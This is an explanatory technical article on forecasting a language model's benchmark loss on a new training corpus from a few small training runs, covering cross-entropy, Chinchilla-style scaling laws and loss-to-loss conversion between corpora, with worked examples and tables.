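# Predicting a large language model's benchmark loss on a new training corpus from small training runs

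## What is being predicted, and the quantities involved

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It learns these probabilities from a corpus, a collection of documents that can contain trillions of words. Developers rarely test a corpus by training a full-size model on it, because that costs too much. Instead, they train a series of small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and use it to estimate how well a large model would perform. A scaling law holds only for the corpus used to fit it, so a developer who changes the corpus has to train a new series of small models or find a way to adapt the old results.

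*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes the situation in which this prediction matters most. A developer has already trained many small models and one large model on a reference corpus, such as general web pages, and is now considering a new corpus, perhaps one with more mathematics or code. The developer can afford a handful of small runs on the new corpus and must use them to decide whether to pay for a large one. In an accompanying plain-language article, Brandfonbrener and colleagues put the cost of the biggest training runs at millions of dollars each. Their own experiments were far smaller but kept the proportions between small and large runs. The small models used at most 4.84 × 10^19 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, the usual unit of training compute), and the large ones used 10^21, about twenty times as many.

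### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Nearly all these curves show cross-entropy loss on the vertical axis. To measure it, the model predicts each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the actual tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", in which the model is given the first three words and the loss on the last word is calculated from the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

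Suppose each word is one token and the model assigned 0.25 to "I", 0.1 to "really", 0.8 to "like" and 0.5 to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.386, 2.303, 0.223 and 0.693. They add up to 4.605, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.151 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.151 ≈ 3.16, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Even small differences in loss matter, since a drop of 0.1 means the typical token became about 10% more probable.

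The average depends on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. If a second tokenizer splits "chocolate" in two, and a model gives the halves probabilities of 0.625 and 0.8, their product is still 0.5. The sentence is as probable as before and the total is still 4.605, but there are now five tokens instead of four, so the loss falls to 0.921 even though the prediction is no better.

The usual fix is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The total of 4.605 nats is 6.644 bits and the sentence is 23 bytes long, so both models score 0.289 bits per byte. In general, bits per byte equals bits per token times tokens per byte.

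Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, computed it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models would all score the same if the tokenizer had no effect, but on English web text their scores differed. The best score came at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, and two published tokenizers with equal vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte. It is safer to use one tokenizer throughout, as *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict many kinds of text, recommends wherever possible. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did this with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2.

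### Training loss, test loss and benchmark loss

Training loss is the average cross-entropy per token on text from the distribution that the model trained on. When no text repeats, the model sees every passage for the first time, so it can't lower this loss by memorising passages. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text of the same kind.

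A model's loss on text from its own training corpus is a poor way to choose between corpora, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others. Computer code, for example, is more predictable than prose. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted scaling laws to six corpora, the loss that an unlimited model would approach was 0.86 for StarCoder (code) and 2.15 for FineWeb (web pages). This difference does not show that StarCoder is the better corpus for a general-purpose model. A fair comparison would measure every model's loss on the same text.

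Test loss here means cross-entropy on any distribution other than the training corpus. Benchmark loss, the kind of test loss to be predicted, is the cross-entropy of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, with the answer written as a continuation of the question.

Schaeffer and Koyejo give an example question from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The question is which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system, and the options are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron. The evaluator gives the model the question without the options, then computes the probability the model assigns to each option as the next words. The table gives invented probabilities for three models of increasing size and assumes that "breathing mask" is two tokens long.

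| Model | Breathing mask | Safety goggles | Rubber gloves | Lead apron | Benchmark loss (nats per token) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Large | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 1.68 | 1 |

The loss column uses only the probability of the right answer, so the small model's loss is −ln(0.010) / 2 = 2.30. Accuracy depends only on how a model ranks the four options, so the medium model has the same accuracy as the small one on this question, even though it gives the right answer a clearly higher probability.

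A benchmark result depends on the format of the question, so a forecast of benchmark loss applies to only one format. An evaluator can score the text of each answer as a continuation of the question, or list the options in the prompt and score the letters A to D. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-NeoX-20B got 72.4% of ARC-Easy right with the first format and 26.5%, close to guessing, with the second.

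### Why forecasters aim at loss

Most people want to know a model's accuracy on a benchmark, but one reason to predict loss instead is that it can improve in small models while their accuracy stays flat. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes three tasks on which models trained with less than roughly 10^22 floating-point operations got almost everything wrong, even though their cross-entropy was already improving. A forecast based only on those models' accuracy would have had to extrapolate from a flat line. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern when accuracy is plotted against training loss. On MMLU, a collection of four-option examination questions, its models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all stayed near 25% accuracy until training loss fell to about 2.2, after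 which accuracy began to rise.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined how each step in scoring a multiple-choice answer affects how predictable performance is from training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

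Accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose the correct one of four options has probability 0.4. The model answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the other three, but not if it is all on one of them. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, and the errors in these forecasts do not cancel in the average.

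Loss also has a weakness as a target, because it can fall without any change in accuracy. In the table above, the total loss on "breathing mask" falls by 1.25 nats between the small model and the large one. Of that, 0.69 comes from the four options together becoming twice as probable, because the large model better predicts what sort of phrase belongs there. The remaining 0.56 comes from "breathing mask" becoming more probable relative to the other options, and only this part can change the accuracy. Schaeffer and Koyejo made this split for 49 trained models that differed in their tokenizers, and the first part accounted for most of the differences in loss in all sixteen of their comparisons. They varied tokenizers, not corpora, but a corpus full of quiz pages could plausibly have a similar effect.

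A graded measure does not guarantee a smooth curve. Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on MMLU with the probability of the correct choice and still found a threshold at a pretraining loss of 2.2.

A comparison by Brandfonbrener and colleagues supports using benchmark loss for this purpose. They plotted benchmark loss against error rate for models trained on each of the six corpora. For each task, the points fell roughly on one curve, whichever corpus the model was trained on, while plots of training loss against error rate gave a different curve for each corpus. So a corpus that lowers benchmark loss probably also lowers the error rate, though this is less certain at high losses on a few tasks. Converting a predicted loss into a predicted accuracy requires a second fitted curve, which the OLMo 2 model ladder, a later forecasting project, provides.

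### The Chinchilla formula

The standard scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models and then a 70-billion-parameter one named Chinchilla. It gives the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, which corresponds to the entropy of the text. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the added loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Researchers fit all five constants (E, A, B, α and β) to the results of finished runs.

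Training compute C can be estimated from the same two numbers as C ≈ 6ND. For each token, the forward pass uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, uses four more operations. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a detailed count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two agreed to within about 10%.

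*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original paper's data points from a published figure and showed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its corrected constants are better for a worked example than those printed in the original paper. They are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the parameter term is 482.01 / 1,350 = 0.357 and the data term is 2085.43 / 5,863 = 0.356. The loss is 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53, and the compute is 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 floating-point operations.

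E is the irreducible loss, and the rest of the loss is reducible, here 0.71. Only the reducible part follows a power law. With Chinchilla's own 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.97. That takes 4,900 times the compute and lowers the total loss by 22%, but it lowers the reducible loss by 78%, from 0.71 to 0.16.

Nobody can observe E, the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' own unrounded constants put it at 1.69 instead of 1.82. Those constants give the same loss for the one-billion-parameter model, 2.53, but 1.92 instead of 1.97 for Chinchilla. Two fits that agree in the middle of the data can therefore disagree beyond it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that poor estimates of irreducible loss cause many of their own method's failures.

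The irreducible loss on a benchmark also depends on the training data. On HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the fitted loss curves level off at 2.12 for models trained on educational web pages and at 2.48 for models trained on code. If those estimates are right, scaling up the models would not close this gap.

Compute alone is enough to predict loss only if every model splits it between parameters and tokens in about the same way. With C fixed at 1.2 × 10^20, changing the split to 100 million parameters and 200 billion tokens raises the loss given by the formula from 2.53 to 2.77. Minimising L at fixed C gives the best split, in which N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale.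 With the corrected constants, this ratio is around 20.

### How to measure a forecast's error

Relative error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual loss, divided by the actual loss. A forecast of 2.60 for a model that reaches 2.53 has a relative error of 2.8%. This measure makes errors look small because the denominator includes the irreducible loss, which a bigger model or more data cannot change. If the reducible loss is 0.70, the same miss of 0.07 is 10% of it.

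R² measures the accuracy of a set of predictions as a whole. It is one minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared differences between the actual losses and their average. If three models have losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.3 and the predictions were 2.9, 2.6 and 2.4, R² is 0.92. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A high R² is easy to get when a set mixes tiny models with much larger ones, because their losses are widely spread, and it does not guarantee accurate predictions for models outside the set.

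An important quantity is the extrapolation factor, which is the compute of the target model divided by the compute of the largest model in the fit. It is about 20 in the experiments of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) shows why this factor matters. The Chinchilla formula described the full original data well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions were visibly worse when it was fitted only to the lower-compute runs and tested on runs with up to 50 times more compute.

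The ambiguity becomes severe at larger extrapolations. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread reflects imperfect optimisation, but they also built an artificial data set on which the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75.

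### Four ways to make the forecast

All four approaches need the benchmark losses of a few small models trained on the new corpus. Two of the approaches also use matched models, which are pairs with the same N and D, one trained on each corpus.

General train-to-test prediction fits a shifted power law from the training losses of the small reference models to the benchmark losses of their matched models trained on the new corpus, then applies it to the training loss of the large reference model. Test-to-test prediction uses the reference models' benchmark losses instead of their training losses, so it needs the large reference model's benchmark loss. A compute-only fit uses only runs on the new corpus. It extrapolates a curve of benchmark loss against C, which requires small runs with a near-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. A full scaling law also uses only the new corpus, but it fits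 benchmark loss to N and D separately, so it needs runs that vary both.

*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) notes that a fit in N and D needs good runs across a broad two-dimensional range, whereas a fit in C needs them only along a single line. The law in N and D has five constants, and the developer in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' scenario has only eight runs to fit them.

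## Carrying a scaling law to a new corpus with eight training runs

A developer with only eight runs on the new corpus can also use dozens of runs on the reference corpus. If the losses on the two corpora are related in a simple way, the developer can fit most of the scaling law to the reference runs and use the eight new runs only to learn how to convert one loss into the other. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained several hundred models to find out whether such a conversion exists and how accurate it is.

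### The training suite

The experiments used six corpora. FineWeb is general web text, and FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages. SlimPajama is a cleaned and deduplicated collection of mostly web text. SmolLM Corpus combines educational web pages with synthetic textbooks and a little Python code. ProofPile 2 contains mathematics, and StarCoder contains computer code.

On each of six corpora, they trained 88 small models (528 in all) with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using 2 × 10^17 to 4.84 × 10^19 floating-point operations per model. They also trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model per corpus with 10^21 operations, and kept these six larger models out of the fits to test extrapolation.

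According to the model file names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the runs cover eight compute budgets, each about 2.2 times the one before, with several model sizes at each budget. At the largest budget, the FineWeb models include one with 230 million parameters trained on 35 billion tokens (about 150 tokens per parameter) and another with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 5.6 billion tokens (fewer than 4 per parameter). The runs therefore include both good and bad ways of using the same compute. The 3.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 50 billion tokens, or about 15 per parameter.

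Each run had its own full learning-rate schedule, a warm-up followed by a decay, and only its final loss counted. A loss taken partway through a longer run would have been too high, because the learning rate would not yet have decayed. The learning rate peaked at 0.001 for every model size, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues caution that their results may not hold under other settings.

### A shifted power law between matched models

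Take a model trained on the reference corpus and its matched model trained on the new corpus, and call their training losses L0 and L1. In the suite, the two losses closely follow a shifted power law:

L1 = K(L0 − E0)^κ + E1

E0 and E1 are the irreducible losses of the two corpora. They come from a separate scaling law for each corpus, so K and κ are the only constants left to fit for each pair. K is the reducible loss on the new corpus when the reducible loss on the reference corpus is one nat. If the exponent κ is 1, the two reducible losses fall in the same proportion, and if it is larger, the reducible loss on the new corpus falls proportionally faster.

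With FineWeb-Edu as the reference corpus and StarCoder as the new one, the published constants are κ = 1.10, K = 0.63, E0 = 1.97 and E1 = 0.85. A model with a loss of 2.97 on FineWeb-Edu has a reducible loss of 1.00. Raising 1.00 to the power κ leaves it unchanged, so the matched model's reducible loss on StarCoder is 0.63 and its total loss is 1.48. A better model with a loss of 2.47 on FineWeb-Edu has a reducible loss of 0.50. Raising this to the power 1.10 gives 0.467, multiplying by 0.63 gives 0.294, and adding 0.85 gives a StarCoder loss of about 1.14. Between the first model and the second, reducible loss falls by 50% on FineWeb-Edu and 53% on StarCoder.

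The table repeats the calculation for all five conversions from FineWeb-Edu, using the constants that Brandfonbrener and colleagues published.

| New corpus | κ | K | E1 | L1 when L0 = 2.97 | L1 when L0 = 2.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.17 | 3.18 | 2.68 |
| SlimPajama | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.97 | 3.02 | 2.51 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.06 |
| ProofPile 2 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 1.32 | 1.92 | 1.61 |
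| StarCoder | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 1.14 |

The loss on FineWeb is roughly the loss on FineWeb-Edu plus 0.2 nats. Mathematics and code differ much more from FineWeb-Edu. Their K is around 0.6, so an improvement in loss on FineWeb-Edu comes with a considerably smaller absolute improvement on those corpora.

Solving the formula for L0 gives the conversion in the other direction, with exponent 1/κ and constant K^(−1/κ). The smallest and largest κ across all the pairs, 0.88 and 1.13, therefore both come from converting between SlimPajama and StarCoder, in opposite directions. The smallest and largest K, 0.55 and 1.72, likewise both come from converting between SmolLM Corpus and ProofPile 2.

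### How the constants of the scaling law translate

A conversion between losses is most useful if it turns the whole scaling law for the reference corpus into one for the new corpus. The Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for parameters and data, does not allow this. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore took a formula that Kaplan and colleagues had proposed in 2020 and added an irreducible loss to it:

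L(N, D) = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

With unlimited data, the reducible loss is (A/N)^α, and with unlimited parameters it is (B/D)^β. Both are ordinary power laws, as in Chinchilla's version. The two formulas differ when both N and D are limited, because this one adds the two contributions before raising the sum to the power β.

For a model with 130 million parameters trained on 2.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the fitted constants give a reducible loss of 0.76 if data were unlimited and 0.61 if parameters were unlimited. A Chinchilla formula with the same two limits would add these two values to get 1.37, but the modified formula gives 0.95.

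To translate the law, start with the one for the reference corpus and mark its constants with a 0:

L0 − E0 = ((A0/N)^(α0/β0) + B0/D)^β0

Substituting this into the shifted power law gives:

L1 − E1 = K((A0/N)^(α0/β0) + B0/D)^(κβ0)

The next step is to move K inside the outer brackets. It has to enter as K^(1/(κβ0)), because the outer exponent then turns it back into K:

L1 − E1 = (K^(1/(κβ0)) × (A0/N)^(α0/β0) + K^(1/(κβ0)) × B0/D)^(κβ0)

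This has the same form as the original law, so comparing the two gives the new constants. The outer exponent gives β1 = κβ0, and the data term gives B1 = K^(1/(κβ0)) × B0. The inner exponent α/β is unchanged, so α scales by the same factor as β, and α1 = κα0. A is raised to the inner exponent, and undoing that exponent gives A1 = K^(1/(κα0)) × A0.

The next table applies these four equations to FineWeb-Edu and sets the result beside the constants fitted directly to the 88 StarCoder runs.

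| Constant | FineWeb-Edu, direct fit | StarCoder, translated | StarCoder, direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.68 × 10^7 | 2.40 × 10^7 | 2.23 × 10^7 |
| B | 8.90 × 10^8 | 3.57 × 10^8 | 3.78 × 10^8 |
| α | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| β | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The two values of β differ noticeably, but the resulting losses are almost the same. For the 130-million-parameter model with 2.6 billion tokens, the translated law and the direct fit both give a StarCoder loss of 1.44. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model with 50 billion tokens, the translated law gives 0.987 and the direct fit gives 0.993.

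The Chinchilla formula keeps its form under the same translation only when κ is 1. The translated reducible loss is K(A/N^α + B/D^β)^κ, which for any other κ is not a sum of one term in N and one in D. If κ were 2, for instance, expanding the square would produce the term 2AB/(N^α D^β), which contains both variables. Two corpora can therefore both follow the Chinchilla formula exactly, with their losses related exactly by the shifted power law, only if they have the same exponents.

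The formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues propose is not the only one compatible with the shifted power law. Any formula that combines N and D into a single quantity and raises it to a free power keeps its form under that law, including a version of the Chinchilla formula with an extra exponent on the sum of its two terms. Brandfonbrener and colleagues claim in one place that no other formula is compatible, but write in another that they do not rule out alternatives.

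They also studied a linear regression model whose data features have power-law variances. The model reproduces a fixed ratio between the losses on two such distributions as the amount of data grows, and an interaction between N and D like the one in their formula. It implies a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes, so it does not reproduce the range of κ in real corpora. It also does not cover losses on a distribution other than the training one.

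### The same best model size on both corpora

If L1 always rises when L0 rises, then for any compute budget the model size with the lowest L0 also has the lowest L1. The shifted power law used for the conversion meets this condition because K and κ are positive. The result does not depend on the formula for the scaling law, since any increasing relation between matched losses keeps the models in the same order.

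For example, the FineWeb-Edu law predicts that with a budget of 10^19 operations, models with 110 million, 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters would have losses of 2.82, 2.64 and 2.83. Converting these to StarCoder losses gives 1.38, 1.25 and 1.38, so the 350-million-parameter model has the lowest loss of the three on both corpora.

The fits to all 88 runs on each corpus offer a partial test. In both formulas, the best model size grows with compute as C^a, where a = β/(α+β), so a should be the same for every corpus. Under the modified formula, a is nearly constant, at 0.52 for the four corpora of mostly web text, 0.51 for StarCoder and 0.50 for ProofPile 2. Under the Chinchilla formula, a is 0.50 for those four corpora but 0.46 for ProofPile 2 and 0.45 for StarCoder.

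The best model size depends on the constants in front as well as the exponents, so it can differ between corpora with equal exponents. At 10^21 operations, the modified formula gives a best size of about 4.2 billion parameters for FineWeb-Edu and 3.4 billion for StarCoder. The Chinchilla formula gives about 4.0 and 2.3 billion. The same runs therefore support the conclusion that the best size is nearly the same for both corpora or that it clearly differs, depending on the formula.

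According to the Chinchilla fit, mistakenly training a 4-billion-parameter model instead of a 2.3-billion-parameter one on StarCoder would raise the loss by only about 0.005 nats at this scale.

The choice of formula can matter far more in larger extrapolations. *Skaling* (2026) compared formulas on the Farseer data, a large published set of training runs. When extended to 2 × 10^25 operations, ten times the compute in the data, the Chinchilla formula gave an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter. A formula that lets N and D interact gave 20 to 40, which agrees with estimates made directly from the measured losses. This favours the interaction in the modified formula, but it does not test whether the best size is the same on different corpora.

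Other training runs support invariance among web corpora. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimated the best ratio of tokens to parameters for two large pools of web pages and several ways of selecting pages from them. The ratio was around 10 to 12 throughout, with no significant trend as compute increased.

It is more doubtful that a scaling law fitted to prose carries over to code. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on code, then checked their fitted laws with three larger runs, each with a budget of 5.36 × 10^21 operations. The loss was 0.2568 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.2538 at 150 and 0.2585 at 424. At this budget, the usual ratio for prose, 20, gives a model of 6.4 billion parameters, but a model of 2.3 billion trained on more data had a lower loss. In their Chinchilla fit, the exponent a works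 out to only 0.38, so the best number of tokens per parameter keeps rising with compute.

This does not cleanly refute the invariance, which concerns training loss. Luo and colleagues trained on public GitHub repositories but measured loss on a private codebase, so theirs is a test loss. Their comparison with prose also relies on earlier fits. Still, like their result, the StarCoder fits above lean towards smaller models and more data. However, *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that the best allocation for code slightly favours parameters over data.

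Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, object that loss-to-loss prediction does not explain in a principled way when the exponents should change. They propose a law for corpora that have lost information, for example through merging different tokens into one. In their law, the exponents stay fixed, the irreducible loss rises, and the data term grows by a factor of ρ^(−ν), where ρ is the share of relevant information that remains and ν is about 0.19 for predicting text. If half the relevant information is lost, the data term grows by 14% and the parameter term does not change. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the best model would then be about 17% smaller.

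That contradicts invariance, although damaging a corpus is not the same as replacing it with another. A translated law has the same best model size as the reference corpus by construction, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether the new corpus needs a different size. Checking this takes at least a few runs on the new corpus with the same compute but different model sizes.

### Eight runs against eighty-eight

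To test the translation with little data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues treated each corpus in turn as the new one and used only eight of its runs. They fitted the shifted power law to the eight matched pairs and used it to translate the reference corpus's law, which they had fitted to all 88 reference runs. For comparison, they also fitted the modified formula directly to the eight new runs and to all 88 runs on the new corpus. The 88-run fit shows roughly how well the formula can do.

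Eight runs do not give a reliable estimate of the new corpus's irreducible loss, E1, so E1 was fitted along with K and κ, unlike in the earlier fits.

The table gives the R² of each law on all 88 models trained on the new corpus. The translation column is an average over the five possible reference corpora. The last column is the root-mean-square error of the independent fit divided by that of the translation, calculated from the R² values.

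| New corpus | All 88 runs | Translation, 8 runs | Independent fit, 8 runs | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.961 | 2.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 2.2 |
| ProofPile 2 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.928 | 2.4 |
| SlimPajama | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.975 | 1.7 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.947 | 2.4 |
| StarCoder | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.450 | 6.3 |

Translation's R² came within 0.002 of that of the fit to all 88 runs on every corpus. The independent fit's R² was fairly high on five of them, but its errors there were around twice as large as the translation's. The independent fit failed badly on StarCoder. This may be due more to one unlucky fit than to StarCoder being code, since ProofPile 2 has a similar K and κ and its independent fit reached an R² of 0.928.

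One training run at each of the eight compute budgets takes about 9 × 10^19 operations in total. A full set of 88 runs, eleven at each budget, would take about 10^21, as much as training the 3.3-billion-parameter model.

Eight runs constrain the full law poorly. Fitting its five constants leaves only three runs' worth of information to average out noise. N and D may also rise together across the runs, in which case the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. This happens in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' later benchmark experiment, which used eight models that were each close to the best size for their budget.

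For example, suppose both exponents in the Chinchilla formula are 0.5 and every run uses 16 tokens per parameter. One law has A = 3,000 and B = 12,000, and another has A = 5,000 and B = 4,000. Both give a reducible loss of 0.60 at 100 million parameters and 1.6 billion tokens, and they agree at every other size with the same ratio, so no number of runs at that ratio would show which is right. But with the same compute used on 25 million parameters and 6.4 billion tokens, the first law gives 0.75 and the second gives 1.05.

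Translation avoids this problem because the 88 reference runs already show how N and D trade off. The eight new runs are needed only to fit a curve relating one loss to another, so they can lie along a single line. Borrowing constants may require even fewer runs. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models. They found that constants from other model families and a single model from the target family were often enough to predict how the target family would scale.

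The experiment omits a useful comparison. One could keep α and β from the reference corpus and fit only A, B and E to the eight new runs. Like the translation, this fit would have three free constants and use information from the reference runs. If it predicted loss nearly as well, most of the translation's benefit would come from using that information rather than from the shifted power law. This is quite possible, since κ is close to 1 for most pairs.

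The R² values also don't measure accuracy on large models, because all 88 test models are small. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that their train-to-train curves extend well to the 3.3-billion-parameter models, but those curves used irreducible losses estimated from all 88 runs on each corpus. They used few runs to predict a large model only in their forecasts of benchmark loss.

The extrapolation is smaller than a factor of 20 in compute suggests. Under the fitted FineWeb-Edu law, the small models' losses range from about 3.7 down to 2.45 nats, and the large model's loss is about 2.22. On the horizontal axis of the train-to-train curve, the forecast therefore extends only 0.23 nats beyond the small models' range, which spans about 1.3 nats.

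An error in E1 would still matter. If E1 is changed from 0.85 to 0.80 in the curve from FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, setting K to 0.69 and κ to 1.01 makes the new curve meet the published one at both ends of the small models' range. Between those ends the curves differ by at most about 0.013 nats, which eight noisy runs could easily fail to detect. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, the new curve predicts a loss of 0.971 instead of 0.987. The difference is under 2% of the total loss, but about 12% of the reducible loss that the published curve predicts.

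## How training loss maps to benchmark loss, and what changes the mapping

The conversions so far relate the training losses of two different models. Forecasting benchmark loss also requires relating a single model's loss on its training corpus to its loss on other text.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then measured the models' loss on Wikipedia, two collections of books and Common Crawl, a general crawl of the web. As models grew, their loss on each of these fell along with their loss on WebText2, and the gap between the two stayed roughly constant. A large model partway through training had about the same loss on the other text as a smaller, fully trained model with the same WebText2 loss. The number of layers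 had no visible effect on this relationship.

If the gap between training loss and benchmark loss is constant, the relation between them is a straight line with a slope of 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that Kaplan and colleagues assumed a linear relation and looked only at text fairly similar to the training corpus. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues included code, mathematics and benchmarks, they found that many of the relations were curved.

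### The floor of a train-to-test curve

Their train-to-test relation is another shifted power law:

L1 = K(L0 − E0)^κ + E1|0

L0 is now a model's training loss, and L1 is the same model's loss on a benchmark or other text. E0 is still the irreducible loss of the training corpus. The new constant, E1|0 (read "1 given 0"), is the lower limit of the curve, the L1 of an ideal model that had learned everything there is to learn from the training corpus.

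Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated E1|0, the irreducible HellaSwag loss for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, by evaluating all 88 small FineWeb-Edu models on HellaSwag. They fitted the full scaling law to these 88 losses, as they had for training loss, and used the irreducible loss from that fit. This assumes that benchmark loss follows the same kind of law in N and D as training loss. With both irreducible losses fixed, they had only K and κ left to fit.

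The table applies the published constants for FineWeb-Edu, where E0 is 1.97, to three training losses. A loss of 2.97 is typical of the small models, 2.47 is close to the lowest loss among them, and 2.22 is roughly what the fitted law gives for the 3.3-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | κ | K | Floor | Loss when L0 = 2.97 | Loss when L0 = 2.47 | Loss when L0 = 2.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
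| HellaSwag | 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.12 | 3.05 | 2.56 | 2.33 |
| MMLU-STEM | 0.53 | 2.35 | 1.41 | 3.76 | 3.04 | 2.54 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.36 | 4.68 | 0.07 | 4.75 | 3.72 | 2.91 |

For ARC-Easy at a training loss of 2.47, for example, the reducible training loss is 0.50, and 0.50^0.36 is 0.779. Multiplying by 4.68 gives 3.65, and adding the floor gives a benchmark loss of 3.72.

### Curves that flatten and curves that steepen

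As training loss falls, the curve flattens if κ is above 1 and steepens if κ is below 1. ARC-Easy loss falls by about 2.1 nats per nat of training loss between training losses of 2.97 and 2.47, and by about 3.2 between 2.47 and 2.22. The HellaSwag curve is nearly straight, and its slope drops only from 0.98 to 0.93.

Even when the curve steepens, multiplying compute by the same factor again can lower benchmark loss by less. Under the FineWeb-Edu law, halving the reducible training loss takes roughly 25 times the compute, even with the best model sizes. Both steps in the table halve it, so they need the same multiple of compute, but ARC-Easy loss falls by 1.03 nats in the first step and by 0.81 in the second.

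Most of the curves that map loss on one training corpus to loss on the text of another are close to straight, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues. The clearest exceptions are the curves from corpora with little or no code, such as FineWeb, to StarCoder. These curves flatten, meaning that a model that keeps getting better at English eventually gains little on code. A plausible reason is that web pages and code share some patterns, which a model learns early, and most of what it learns about web pages afterward does not help it predict code.

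The floors also show how much information about the target text is missing from a corpus. Brandfonbrener and colleagues extrapolated each curve to its floor and found that the floor was often well above the loss a model could reach by training directly on the target text. This was true even between SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, which seem fairly similar.

Benchmark loss usually falls faster relative to training loss as training loss gets lower. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that questions like those in ARC-Easy resemble rare parts of the corpus, which models learn to predict only when they are larger or trained for longer. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a corpus depend on school science. A model that improves by a full nat on those tokens lowers its average training loss by only 0.01 nats, but its loss on science questions could fall by far more. If models learn common patterns first,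 such gains come late, when average training loss is barely falling. This explanation fits the shape of the curves, but nobody has checked it by measuring the loss on the rare passages.

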